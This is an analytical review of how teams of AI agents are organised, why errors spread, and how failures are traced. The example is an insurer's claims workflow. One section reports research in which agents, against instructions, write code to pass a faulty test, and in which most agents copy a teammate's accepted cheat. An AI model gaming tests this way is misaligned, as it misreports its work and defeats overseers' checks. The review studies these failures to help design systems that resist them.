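The size of burden $k$ in that event is $b_{k,e}$, and the weight $w_k$ sets how much it counts. In the dripping-pipe claim, one burden is the tokens and waiting time, and another is the handoff itself. A third is compression loss, which occurs when the letter is reduced to a few fields. A fourth is semantic drift, a gradual change of meaning, such as "dripping since January" becoming "leak in January". The last two are checking and governance. Adding the weighted burdens across all events gives the total burden of the run.

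Liu then scores each arrangement by its "collective efficiency":

$$CE = \frac{Q \times P(S)}{1 + \lambda \, Cost}$$

Here $Q$ is the quality of the work, $P(S)$ is the probability of success, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of $Cost$. $Cost$ includes computing, checking, management and the contextual transaction cost. The contextual transaction cost also includes checking, so the formula may count checking twice.

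Liu applied this to 8,000 simulated tasks, without using language models. The tasks differed in seven ways, including how easily they divided into parts, how much the parts depended on one another and how easy the result was to check. Liu ran each task through seven forms of organisation.

| Form | Quality | Success | Cost | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive: an orchestrator picks a form for each task | 57.83 | 63.9% | 5.30 | 24.23 |
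| Shared memory | 55.58 | 59.4% | 7.48 | 20.41 |
| Market: agents take parts under structured contracts | 47.17 | 45.8% | 10.30 | 12.83 |
| Single agent | 43.84 | 39.4% | 4.04 | 12.80 |
| Pipeline | 37.67 | 33.8% | 9.04 | 8.52 |
| Hierarchy under a manager | 32.35 | 28.3% | 21.38 | 4.89 |
| Committee that debates | 1.74 | 15.2% | 70.84 | 0.11 |

In the simulation, the pipeline is a third less efficient than a single agent, and the hierarchy is 62% less efficient. Shared memory performs best among the fixed arrangements. An orchestrator that changes the arrangement to suit the task performs best overall, so the simulation doesn't show that flat designs are always better.

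Liu doesn't publish the cost weights, which may decide the ranking. They don't do so through the efficiency formula, because ranking the seven forms by quality or by success gives the same order as ranking them by efficiency. But the weights could still affect quality and success, which also come from the simulation. Liu's theory subtracts contextual transaction cost from the gains of specialisation, parallel work, diversity and checking. If the simulation does the same, any form whose handoffs add a lot of this cost has to produce worse results. The committee's quality of 1.74 suggests that the assumptions are strong, since it implies that agents who debate produce almost nothing of value.

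The simulation is more useful for showing how the parts of the theory fit together. Efficiency was about the same in the two quartiles with the lowest contextual transaction costs (18.18 and 19.46), then fell to 8.68 and 1.56 in the other two. Some handoffs therefore have benefits that offset their overhead. When agents debated in free text, the most efficient team size was one. With structured shared memory, larger teams helped only if the agents' errors were not closely correlated.

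Liu also tested four of the forms with real language models, on software repair, questions about long documents, legal review and summaries of research. Liu ran each form 12 times on small commercial models.

| Form | Quality | Successful runs | Contextual transaction cost | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 92.04 | 12 | 0.93 | 81.44 |
| Adaptive | 92.61 | 12 | 6.99 | 53.57 |
| Shared memory | 94.06 | 12 | 9.79 | 45.11 |
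| Pipeline | 89.04 | 10 | 8.57 | 39.94 |

Here the single agent is the most efficient by far, but the weights affect the result. Shared memory produced slightly better work than the single agent and succeeded just as often, so it ranks lower only because of its cost. Its contextual transaction cost was also higher than the pipeline's, contrary to the simulation's assumption. In eight runs per form on small open models, the pipeline beat shared memory on both quality and efficiency.

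These samples are tiny, and the wording of the instructions may matter more than how the agents are arranged. With one of the open models, the single agent's efficiency ranged from 17 to 63 across four prompt styles. Liu did not test a hierarchy with real models, so only the simulation supports the claim that hierarchies do worse than pipelines. In the filings experiment, which did use real models, the supervised system was more accurate than the pipeline but cost more.

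### Shared memory and the missing owner

In a shared-memory design, agents read from and write to a common store instead of sending each other messages. A team of twenty needs only twenty links, one from each member to the store. Anthropic describes a research team in which one agent reads academic papers and another reads industry reports. When the first agent records the name of an important researcher, the second can immediately look into that person's company. The team can also carry on if one member stops. The flat teams that beat managed ones in the study by Wang and colleagues used a forum as their common store.

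The contents of the store matter. Dochkina's lowest-scoring arrangement also had a shared memory, but it held roles from past tasks and nothing about the current one. Once a wrong date is in the store, everybody may work from it. Agents can also duplicate each other's work, or keep replying to each other's notes without making progress. Anthropic therefore recommends a rule for stopping, such as a time limit or a set number of rounds with no new findings.

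The more serious objection to a mesh is that nobody is responsible for the outcome. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, gave its agents equal status and had them coordinate through one shared file, where each agent claimed a task and noted its progress. Only one agent could change the file at a time, to stop two from taking the same task. Agents held the file for too long or failed to release it, and twenty of them got through about as much work as two or three.

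Handling the file differently removed much of the waiting, but the agents still made small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for a hard problem. In a claims department run this way, twenty agents might settle the claims for cracked phone screens and leave a disputed house fire claim open.

Cursor's solution was a form of tiered command. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin describes a planner that owns the whole project and can give parts of it to other planners. Each worker completes a single task and sends back the result with a note on its concerns, findings and departures from the plan. Cursor kept the planners but removed one layer of control, an agent that checked and merged everybody's work, because hundreds of workers had to queue for it.

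Defenders of the mesh can reply that a case can have an owner without having a manager. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026) recommends a written roster of what each person and agent owns. People and agents work in shared threads, so any of them can pick up where another left off. One team at Anthropic used this approach on a large backlog of software tasks. Some agents read every item, checked whether anybody was already working on it and scored its complexity. Others wrote the code for the easier items, and at first people reviewed every decision. The difficult items stayed on a list that people could see. Anthropic sells software for such teams, and its account of its own practice has no comparison group.

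At an insurer, the owner could be an employee whose name stays on the claim until it closes. The agents would still pass work directly to one another, and the owner wouldn't assign steps or read every handoff. The claim would go to the owner if it hadn't moved for two days, or if two agents had sent it back and forth three times. The insurer would have to limit how many claims each employee owns, because someone with hundreds may start approving them without proper review.

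## Whether a supervisor contains errors or concentrates them

An orchestrator can stop a worker's mistake from spreading, but because it writes everyone's instructions, its own mistakes can reach the whole team. Researchers have measured both effects, mostly by planting faults in teams of agents. In one experiment, tiered command lost less to a fault than any other arrangement, while in another it lost almost everything. Most of this apparent conflict is explained by whether the fault started with a worker, with the orchestrator, or in a message between them.

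### What the figure of 17.2 measures

Kim and colleagues tested 260 configurations, each combining a model, one of their five arrangements and one of six benchmarks. The benchmarks cover web research, financial analysis, crafting objects in Minecraft, office work, software repair and command-line tasks. The researchers matched the tools, instructions and token budgets, so a team couldn't win just by using more tokens.

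The results depended heavily on the task. In financial analysis, teams with an orchestrator succeeded on 63.1% of tasks and single agents on 34.9%. In Minecraft, single agents succeeded on 56.8%, teams with an orchestrator on 28.2%, and agents working independently on 17.0%. A single agent could craft a stone wall in three moves, each depending on the last. The orchestrator split the recipe, the inventory and the crafting among three agents, which used up tokens on messages. Across all the benchmarks, teams with an orchestrator succeeded 46.3% of the time and single agents 46.6%.

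Kim and colleagues also report that errors grew 17.2-fold among independent agents and 4.4-fold under an orchestrator. The first version of their paper, from December 2025, defines this "error amplification" as the team's error rate divided by the single agent's:

$$A_e = \frac{E_{\text{team}}}{E_{\text{single}}}$$

The 17.2 can't be a ratio of failure rates, because single agents failed on 53.4% of tasks and 17.2 times that is 918%. The revised version of April 2026 keeps the ratio as a "task-level" measure and calls the 17.2 a "trace-level" factor. This factor estimates, from the tokens in the traces, how much coordination failures compound as agents interact. The paper gives no formula for it and uses one value per arrangement for all six benchmarks.

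The paper also reports a third measure, the rate of factual errors. Independent agents made 4.6% more factual errors than a single agent, while teams in which somebody checked the work made 22.7% fewer. The 22.7% figure is an average across orchestrators, debating peers and the hybrid of the two.

| Measure, with a single agent = 1 | Independent agents | With an orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| Trace-level amplification | 17.2 | 4.4 |
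| Failed tasks (calculated from average success rates) | 1.18 | 1.01 |
| Factual errors | 1.05 | 0.77 (average of all teams with checking) |

The lower two rows are the relevant ones for an insurer concerned about wrong payments. An orchestrator helps on those measures, but by far less than a reader might infer from the 17.2-to-4.4 drop.

Kim and colleagues then built a statistical model to predict how well a configuration would perform. Its cross-validated $R^2$ is 0.373, so it explains about 37% of the variation in results it wasn't fitted to. The amplification factor has no significant effect of its own in this model ($p = 0.66$). The model correctly predicts the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations, but for three newer language models it wrongly predicted every time that the hybrid would be best.

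Teams of agents add less once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks, and this finding has the strongest statistical support. If one agent could settle 815 of 1,000 claims correctly, the insurer should expect little benefit from adding more agents and an orchestrator.

### How many errors an orchestrator has to catch

A simple account of the drop from 17.2 to 4.4 is that the orchestrator catches some of the workers' errors before they spread. Let $A_0$ be the amplification without an orchestrator and $d$ the share of worker errors that the orchestrator catches. Only the remaining $1-d$ can spread, so the amplification with an orchestrator is

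$$A_1 = (1-d)\,A_0, \qquad d = 1 - \frac{4.4}{17.2} \approx 0.74$$

An orchestrator that caught 74% of errors would cut the insurer's 185 wrong claims in every 1,000 to about 47. This calculation needs five assumptions:

- Workers make the same errors with and without an orchestrator.
- The errors it misses do as much damage, on average, as the ones it catches would have done.
- Somebody corrects every error it catches, and a caught error does no further harm.
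- The orchestrator makes no errors of its own.
- Amplification is proportional to the number of errors that get through.

The last assumption is doubtful for a factor based on tokens in a trace. The same calculation with factual errors gives $d = 1 - 0.773/1.046 \approx 0.26$, which leaves 137 wrong claims instead of 47. This estimate isn't for orchestrators alone, because the 22.7% reduction includes the debating peers.

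The catch rate also varies with the kind of error. In the traces that Kim and colleagues examined, independent agents overlooked information from earlier in the task at a rate of 24.1%, compared with 8.3% for agents under an orchestrator, which implies a $d$ of 0.66. For accumulated numerical errors, the rates were 23.2% and 18.3%, which implies a $d$ of 0.21. On a claim for a burst pipe, an orchestrator would be more likely to catch the loss worker ignoring the slow drip than converting a foreign invoice at the wrong rate.

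Dropping the assumption of a faultless orchestrator changes the result a lot. Let $w$ be the share of claims that are wrong before the orchestrator checks them, and $h$ the share of otherwise correct claims that it spoils. The share of correct claims at the end is $(1-h)(1-(1-d)w)$. This is better than having no orchestrator only if

$$d > \frac{h\,(1-w)}{w\,(1-h)}$$

With 185 wrong claims and an orchestrator that spoils 5% of the correct ones, the catch rate $d$ must be above 0.23 for the orchestrator to reduce the number of wrong claims. At the optimistic rate of 0.74, the insurer ends up with 95 wrong claims. At 0.26 it ends up with 180, so paying for the orchestrator has reduced the total by only five.

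The condition gets harder to meet as the workers improve. If only 50 of 1,000 claims were wrong, an orchestrator that turned 5% of the correct ones into errors would have to catch about 48 of the 50 to break even. An insurer might do better to spend its money on the workers. In web research, Kim and colleagues found that a weak orchestrator with strong workers beat a strong orchestrator with weak workers in all three model families. With Claude models, the weak orchestrator with strong workers scored 42%, against 37% for the reverse.

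### When a worker makes the mistake

Tiered command got its best result in an earlier experiment. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, made one agent faulty in each of six systems running on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o. They either rewrote the agent's instructions to make it produce subtle mistakes or used a program to insert errors into its messages, normally in a fifth of the lines. They didn't tell the other agents about the fault.

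Performance across programming, arithmetic, translation and text evaluation fell by 5.5% in the hierarchical systems, by 10.5% in flat systems (where agents exchange messages in both directions) and by 23.7% in linear systems (pipelines).

In all six systems the faulty agent was a worker, such as a coder or a debater, and never the judge at the top, so the experiment measures only how well a sound supervisor handles a faulty worker. Huang and colleagues attribute the result to the higher-level agents seeing several answers to the same subtask, an advantage that many orchestrators lack.

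Suppose three loss assessors estimate the damage to the same flooded kitchen at 4,200, 4,300 and 9,000 dollars. The orchestrator can see that the last figure needs another look. If only one assessor does the job and reports 9,000 dollars, the orchestrator has nothing to compare it with. The insurer would normally run tiered command this way, with one worker per step, and adding a comparison like the one above would mean paying for three assessments.

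The damage also depended on the task. The loss was 22.6% in programming and 4.7% in translation, probably because one wrong line can break a program, while a clumsy word rarely ruins a translation. An error in a policy number or date is more like an error in code.

Pipelines and flat teams can recover much of the loss without a supervisor. Huang and colleagues told every agent to challenge what it received, and added an inspector that reviewed and corrected messages. Together, the two measures recovered up to 96.4% of the lost performance in the more vulnerable of the systems they tested. This agrees with the filings experiment, where the correction loop outperformed the supervisor.

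### When the orchestrator makes the mistake

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, tested the missing case, a fault at the top. They used two frameworks for building agent teams, LangGraph and CrewAI, in which a hub directs the workers. They planted an error with either the hub or a worker and measured how many agents then repeated or relied on it. An agent that rejected the error didn't count.

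| Framework | Error starts with a worker | Error starts with the hub |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 9.7% | 100% |
| CrewAI | 15.9% | 100% |

A worker's error can reach the other workers only if the hub accepts it. The hub's own error goes straight to all of them.

Xie and colleagues describe the spread with a model borrowed from the study of contagion. Let $s_i(t)$ be the probability that agent $i$ has adopted the error at round $t$. In the next round it is

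$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + \bigl(1-s_i(t)\bigr)\Bigl[1-\prod_{j}\bigl(1-\beta\,s_j(t)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The product covers every agent $j$ whose output agent $i$ reads. $\beta$ is the chance that agent $i$ picks up the error from one such agent in one round, and $\delta$ is the chance that it later drops the error. The first term covers agents that already have the error and keep it, and the second covers those that newly pick it up.

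When Xie and colleagues fitted the model to their data, $\beta$ was 0.67 with a hub, 0.37 in a mesh and 0.92 in a chain. In a mesh, an agent has a 37% chance of adopting the error in the next round if one colleague is infected, and a 75% chance ($1 - 0.63^3$) if three are. A worker with an infected hub has only one source of error, but after three rounds it has a 96% chance of having adopted the error. The fitted $\delta$ was at most 0.025 in every arrangement, so agents almost never dropped an error they had accepted.

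Whether an orchestrator helps on balance depends on how often it starts the errors. Suppose a team has an orchestrator and four workers, each equally likely to start an error. In the LangGraph figures, an error reaches 100% of the team if it starts with the orchestrator and 9.7% if it starts with a worker, so the average is $0.2 \times 100\% + 0.8 \times 9.7\%$, or about 28%. In a pipeline of four equally error-prone stations that always pass errors on, an error at the first station reaches all four and an error at the last reaches only that one, for an average of 62.5%. The orchestrator would have to start about 58% of its team's errors for the team's average to match the pipeline's.

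That comparison counts agents, but the insurer cares about claims. If a reading worker gets the date wrong on one file, one claim is at risk. If the orchestrator has an old rule that customers pay the first 300 dollars of a loss, instead of the current 500, it may put the old figure into every assignment. All 1,000 payments could then be 200 dollars too high. The workers would all use the same wrong figure, so comparing their results wouldn't reveal the mistake. Someone would have to compare the orchestrator's instructions with the policy.

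The 100% figures probably overstate how easily an ordinary mistake would spread. In a related test of six frameworks, Xie and colleagues put an outdated notice about a data source into the first agent's standing instructions, which models tend to follow closely. The error reached every agent in five of the frameworks, including some with a reviewer. A bare false claim in an ordinary message reached the final product in fewer than 12% of tasks in every setting but one. With added wording such as "per company policy", the claim reached the final product in at least 85% of tasks in five of the six frameworks.

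Apparent authority seems to matter a great deal, which is bad news for tiered command. Workers receive an orchestrator's mistakes as instructions.

### When the message goes wrong

*When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the worst result for tiered command. The agents' own work was fine, but the researchers interfered with the messages between them in more than 29,000 runs. Some messages never arrived, and others arrived late, incomplete, out of date or altered. The 100 tasks included online shopping, website administration, software repair and office work.

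Their main measure is the share of runs that fail because of the fault:

$$L = \frac{\text{runs that succeed without the fault and fail with it}}{\text{runs that succeed without the fault}}$$

This loss was between 96.5% and 97.2% for both the sequential and hierarchical arrangements, depending on the language model. For the "flat" arrangement, it was between 36.8% and 61.6%.

In the sequential arrangement, a planner instructs a worker, the worker sends its evidence to a verifier, and the verifier passes it to an agent that makes the decision. The flat arrangement is this same chain, not a mesh, with a direct path added from the worker to the deciding agent. A copy of the evidence takes that path before the fault can affect it, so the deciding agent still has the evidence if the message to the verifier goes missing. In the hierarchical arrangement, a supervisor receives only one copy of the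 worker's evidence, through a single path.

The direct path helps only if the fault comes after the worker has produced the evidence:

| Fault | Gain in success rate from the direct path |
|---|---|
| The request never reaches the worker | at most 0.5 points |
| A tool's result never gets back to the team | at most 0.7 points |
| The worker's evidence arrives with altered content | 41.3 to 42.3 points |
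| The worker's evidence never arrives | 66.5 to 66.6 points |

In the main test, five of the six kinds of fault affected the evidence handoff, exactly where the flat arrangement had a spare copy. The large gap between the arrangements is therefore due largely to the choice of faults. It is good evidence for sending important results by two paths, but little evidence on whether a team should have a supervisor. For example, an insurer could keep its orchestrator and send the loss assessor's report to both the orchestrator and the payment system.

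For example, an assessor might value a kitchen at 4,200 dollars and send the report to the orchestrator, with a spare copy to the payment system. If the orchestrator's report disappears, the payment system still has the figure and the claim doesn't stall. If the report arrives with one of its three invoices missing, the payment system can compare the copies and find the gap. But if the assessor valued the wrong kitchen, both copies are wrong and the spare doesn't help.

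The scoring also makes the losses look worse than a count of wrong answers would. For some tasks, a run succeeded only if the right evidence reached the end of the chain. In one forum task, the team gave the expected answer but failed because three pieces of evidence were missing. An insurer that has to justify its payments might want the same rule.

Zhou and colleagues call a failure silent when the run continues with no immediate sign of trouble. None of the failures from missing or late evidence were silent, while 76.2% of those from incomplete messages were. The direct path reduced silent failures only slightly, from 17.6% of runs to 16.6%, but it prevented so many obvious failures that the silent share of all failures rose from 18.6% to 51.6%. An insurer with a second path would have fewer failed claims but would be less likely to notice the ones that remained.

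A team can also recover by getting the information again. In 110 website administration runs without the direct path, a tool's result went missing while the worker was still using the site. In 82 of them, the worker later received another table from the site, and 74 of those runs succeeded. The other 28 all failed. A claims agent that can reopen the policy file can recover the same way, whoever is in charge. Switching to a different language model helped much less, rescuing at most 4.5% of failed runs.

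### When workers copy one another

In the experiments so far, agents passed on a fault unintentionally. Agents can also pick up bad behaviour by watching other agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. An agent could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or cheat, against instructions, by writing code that passed the faulty test.

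The same incentive could arise in a claims department. Suppose the payment form requires a date of loss, and some customers don't give one. The rules require the reading agent to ask the customer, but it can get the claim through by entering the date of the letter instead.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's code, marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Models differed widely, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it could see an accepted cheat.

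In one experiment, an AI reviewer did little to stop cheating, even though it read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Of 172 workers, 59 (34%) still cheated after seeing the cheat in the record, where it was nearly always labelled "rejected". Under the simple account above, the reviewer's $d$ was over 0.99 and the cheating should have stopped, but that account assumes that a caught error does no further harm. The assumption failed here because the rejected code was still visible and showed the other agents how to pass the test.

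Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the round after the first cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When planted honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds instead of 30%. In these networks, the cheating didn't carry over to the next problem, on which all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

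Agents can easily copy each other in a mesh or through a shared memory, but they have little opportunity under strict tiered command, where workers see only their own assignments. Vaid didn't test that arrangement. Its protection would disappear if the orchestrator accepted the false date and sent the claim round as an example of good work. If 20 reading agents behaved like the programming agents, about 19 would copy the shortcut after the orchestrator accepted it, and about seven would if the orchestrator rejected it but left it on view. The insurer should therefore remove rejected work from shared records and tell the agents why the shortcut is wrong. In smaller teams, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

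Warnings are much less effective once the system has approved the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, and 82% did when it was marked as accepted. Like other errors that start at the hub, a wrong approval from the top is hard for a colleague to undo.

### Teams without people

All five experiments tested teams made up entirely of AI agents, so none measures $d$ for a person. A claims manager might catch more errors than an AI orchestrator, because the manager knows the customers and makes different mistakes from the agents. But after approving 200 sound claims in a row, the manager might catch fewer. Other experiments test how often people catch an agent's errors.

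Errors could also spread differently. An experienced roof assessor given the wrong 300-dollar rule in an assignment may know the current one and phone the manager, whereas the workers in the hub experiment all accepted the error. But an employee could feel less able to contradict the person in charge than a colleague of equal rank would. The experiments can't show which is more common, or whether an agent takes a correction more seriously from a person than from another agent.

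Speed also matters, because an error can spread through a team of agents in a few rounds, before a person reviews the work at the end of the day. If the orchestrator sends out the wrong rule at nine in the morning, a manager who reads the instructions before work starts can protect all 1,000 claims, while one who samples payments at five can only find out how many went wrong.

Except for the comparison by Kim and colleagues, these experiments also relied mainly on faults or cheats that the researchers planted, so they show what happens after a fault in a given place but not how often real faults start there. An insurer has good reason to add an orchestrator if its workers often misread files, and to worry about the one it already has if its rules change every month. To find out which case is closer to its own, it has to trace its failures back to where they began.

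## Finding the step that failed

Suppose an auditor discovers that the insurer paid $5,600 for a flooded kitchen when it owed $3,700. The trace has 40 entries from an orchestrator and four workers. To fix the cause, the insurer must find out which agent went wrong and at which step. Researchers call this failure attribution, and most test whether a language model can do it by reading the trace.

They score the model on agent-level accuracy, the share of failed runs for which it names the right agent, and step-level accuracy, the share for which it names the exact step. The step is harder to find because one agent may act ten times in a run. The insurer can tell from the agent's name whose instructions to examine, but needs the step to see what is wrong with them.

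### Which step counts as decisive

Most tests assume that each failed run has one decisive step, but they define that step differently. In the kitchen claim, the loss agent listed a freezer for $1,900 at step 4, although the customer never sent an invoice for one. At step 6 a checking agent, whose job was to compare every amount with an invoice, let the freezer through, and the insurer paid at step 7.

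One definition comes from Who&When, a benchmark from 2025. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, state it formally: the decisive step is the earliest one whose correction would have made the run succeed. Let $\tilde\tau^{(i)}$ be the failed run with step $i$ corrected and everything after it free to unfold again, and let $Z$ be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. The decisive step is then

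$$i^* = \min\{\,i : Z(\tilde\tau^{(i)}) = 0\,\}$$

Correcting either step 4 or step 6 would have led to the right payment. Step 4 is earlier, so the failure is attributed to the loss agent.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, use a different definition for their benchmark, TraceElephant. They look for the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable:

$$t^* = \min\{\,t : \text{every feasible continuation after step } t \text{ fails}\,\}$$

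The checking agent could still have caught the error after step 4, but no checks remained after step 6. Chen and colleagues would therefore assign this failure to the checker, and they give a very similar case as an example. A model that answers "the loss agent, step 4" would be right by the Who&When definition but wrong by TraceElephant's.

Taken literally, "inevitable" is too strict, because the payment agent might have noticed the freezer by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore use roles to decide, and count an error as recoverable for as long as some later agent has the explicit task of catching it.

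Mistakes also differ in how easily a later agent can repair them. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents can notice missing information and look it up, while an invented fact is hard to verify and tends to persist. If the loss agent had left the freezer's price blank, the checker would probably have asked about it.

The same paper covers failures that no single correction would fix. If the cover agent had also forgotten that the customer pays the first 500 dollars, the insurer would have paid 6,100 dollars, and correcting only one mistake would still have left the payment wrong. In such cases, the decisive step is the one whose correction reduces the failure most, which here is the step with the freezer mistake.

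### If the checker is a person

TraceElephant's teams include no people, but its rule is easy to apply to a person. Suppose an employee takes the last of the four steps in the claims process and has to check the whole claim before approving payment. If each step is right 95% of the time, about 143 of 1,000 claims are already wrong when they reach the employee. If the employee catches none of these and gets another 43 wrong, then under TraceElephant's rule the employee is responsible for all of the roughly 185 wrong claims. Under the Who&When definition, the agents that made the earlier mistakes are responsible for the 143.

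Under the TraceElephant rule, responsibility depends on whether checking was part of the role, regardless of whether the checker had the time or documents to do it. An employee with thirty seconds per claim and no invoices on the screen would still be responsible. This is close to the "moral crumple zone" that Masters and colleagues want to avoid.

The rule helps find checks that don't work. But an insurer that relied on it alone might keep retraining its approvers and never learn that the loss agent makes up freezers. It would do better to record both the step where an error started and every check that missed it.

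### The first tests

MAST, one of two research projects from 2025 that shaped this field, lists 14 ways in which teams of agents fail, based on more than 1,600 traces. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) concludes from MAST that poor coordination and poor system design do as much harm as the errors of individual models. MAST's labels describe a whole run, so an insurer could use them to learn that most of its failures are coordination failures, but not to find the entry in the trace where coordination broke down on a particular claim.

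Who&When added step labels by having human experts read 184 failed runs and mark the responsible agent and the decisive step in each. Of these runs, 58 came from Microsoft's Magentic-One and are up to 130 steps long. The other 126 came from CaptainAgent, which puts together a new team for each task, and are shorter, averaging about nine steps.

The benchmark introduced three ways of asking a model for the answer. The model can read the whole trace at once, or read one step at a time and stop when it sees the mistake, or repeatedly decide which half of the trace contains the mistake. Liao and colleagues list the early scores:

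| Method | Agent, longer traces | Step, longer traces | Agent, shorter traces | Step, shorter traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| Whole trace at once | 48.3% | 5.2% | 59.5% | 15.9% |
| One step at a time | 34.3% | 6.9% | 28.3% | 17.8% |
| Repeated halving | 36.2% | 6.9% | 30.1% | 16.6% |

Reading the whole trace at once helped noticeably to find the agent at fault. All three methods were barely better than guessing at finding the step that failed on the longer traces, and slightly worse than guessing on the shorter ones.

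### Newer models on the same traces

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) repeated the test with recent models. On the longer traces, Claude Opus 5 identified the right agent in 82% of cases and the right step in 36%. The older Opus 4.8 had the best step score, 39%. On the shorter traces, GPT-5.6 Terra had the best step score, 52%.

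These percentages come from very few traces. The exact scores of 82.14%, 35.71% and 39.29% are 23, 10 and 11 out of 28, and all the other scores on the longer traces are also multiples of 1/28. Scores on the shorter traces are multiples of 1/63. Zheng and colleagues therefore seem to have tested on about half of Who&When, probably because they needed the other half to train the probes described below.

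Opus 4.8 leads Opus 5 by only one trace out of 28. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 5 is about 21% to 54% for step accuracy and about 64% to 92% for agent accuracy. The test is too small to rank the leading models, but it shows that they name the right agent much more reliably than the right step. In 13 of the 28 traces, Opus 5 named the right agent but the wrong step.

On the longer traces, the closed models found 7 to 11 of the 28 steps, while the much smaller open models found 0 to 3. Zheng and colleagues say that the closed models only modestly outperform the smaller ones on these traces. That is fair for identifying agents, where the small Gemma 4B model reached 61%, but it understates the closed models' progress on steps.

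### What models encode but don't state

When a model reads a trace, each of its layers represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. These may contain information that the model's answer leaves out. Zheng and colleagues took the activations at the end of each step and trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to give the failing step a high score. On a new trace, the probe selects the step with the highest score.

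Zheng and colleagues looked for the failed step using seven open models of up to 7 billion parameters. Asking Qwen 7B directly, with the best of three prompting methods, found the step in 14% of the shorter traces and 7% of the longer ones. A probe on the same model's activations found it in 48% of the shorter traces and 29% of the longer ones. They call this difference a "knows-but-won't-say gap".

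Zheng and colleagues also tried to close the gap by changing how the model computes its answer. A transformer's attention heads determine which earlier words it draws on at each point. Some heads, the "locators", concentrate on the failing step, while others, the "writers", have the most influence on the answer. The researchers used a vote among up to five locators to choose a step, then adjusted the writers' signals to favour it. This "grafting" raised Qwen 7B's score to 30% on the shorter traces and 11% on the longer ones. With grafting, then, the model's answers can use some of the information that the probe finds.

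The comparison favours the probe, however, because only the probe was trained on labelled failures. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a far simpler program that looks only at the words and letter sequences in each step. On 126 Who&When failures, it ranked the right step first 37% of the time. Some of the probe's advantage may therefore come from learning what failing steps usually look like in this benchmark. An insurer that uses Opus 5 couldn't apply probes or grafting anyway, since both need access to the model's internals.

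### Convincing explanations of the wrong step

*Fine-MFA* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) collects 270 failed runs by agents that work from images, either on a computer screen or in a simulated physical setting. In one run, an agent processing a reimbursement misread grade B as grade A at step 26. At step 75 it applied an allowance of 100% instead of 80%, and at step 83 it entered an amount that was too high.

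The models had to locate the source of each failure, classify it, cite evidence and reconstruct how the error led to the result. GPT-5.6 Sol did best overall when it could use tools to search the trace. It scored 76 out of 100 for its evidence but only 39 for locating the source, on a scale that gives partial credit for near misses. Claude Sonnet 5.5, with the same tools, scored 56 and 36.

Reconstructing the chain of events went even worse. GPT-5.6 Sol's account of how the error spread scored 85 out of 100 for support from the trace, but when Zhao and colleagues compared it with the experts' version, it scored only 15 for the events and 3 for the links between them. GPT-5.6 Sol also helped judge the evidence and support, so its high scores on those two measures may be inflated. A claims manager could easily receive a well-written report that includes real quotations from the file but identifies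 the wrong step.

A correct diagnosis doesn't guarantee a repair either. Zhao and colleagues gave five models the experts' diagnosis and had them try to rescue the failed tasks. The models succeeded in 31% of attempts when told the location and type of error, and in 32% when also given the evidence and the chain of consequences. The insurer may benefit more from using a diagnosis to prevent the next failure.

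### How far experts agree

A model can match the experts' answer only if the experts agree on one. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026), three experts independently reviewed 289 failed runs and marked every step they thought had caused the failure. They disagreed about which step was to blame in up to about 60% of cases.

Experts often disagreed about which step failed because they had different ideas of what the agents should have done. If one expects the team to search the web first and another accepts starting with code, they will object to different steps. In and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks made models look worse than they are by accepting only one answer where several are reasonable. When they ran the models several times, the combined answers matched the range of expert views well.

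That result is less reassuring for an insurer that wants one answer, because more guesses and more acceptable answers each make a match easier. The experts also disagreed partly because In and colleagues deliberately gave them no common view of what a correct run looks like.

TraceElephant's three annotators used a shared definition and agreed fairly well. Before discussing the difficult cases, they scored 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. An insurer should therefore settle on a definition before it asks staff to investigate failures. In and colleagues suggest first repairing the steps that every reviewer marks.

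### What the log has to contain

Who&When records each agent's output but not its input. Suppose the cover agent approves cover for damage that happened in June, under a policy that expired in March. From the outputs alone, the cover agent looks responsible. But if its input said "valid until December", the reading agent made the mistake. Chen and colleagues judge that in at least 21% of Who&When's cases, a developer couldn't reliably find the step that failed from the outputs alone.

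They built TraceElephant to include the missing information. They ran three systems 380 times and kept the 220 failures: 91 from Magentic-One, 85 from CaptainAgent and 44 from SWE-Agent, a single agent that repairs software. Each trace holds the full input and output of every step, and metadata such as the agents' standing instructions, their tools and the system's design.

Chen and colleagues then removed parts of the record to see how much each one mattered. A GPT-4o agent did the diagnosis and could move around the trace and open individual steps.

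| What the log contains | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
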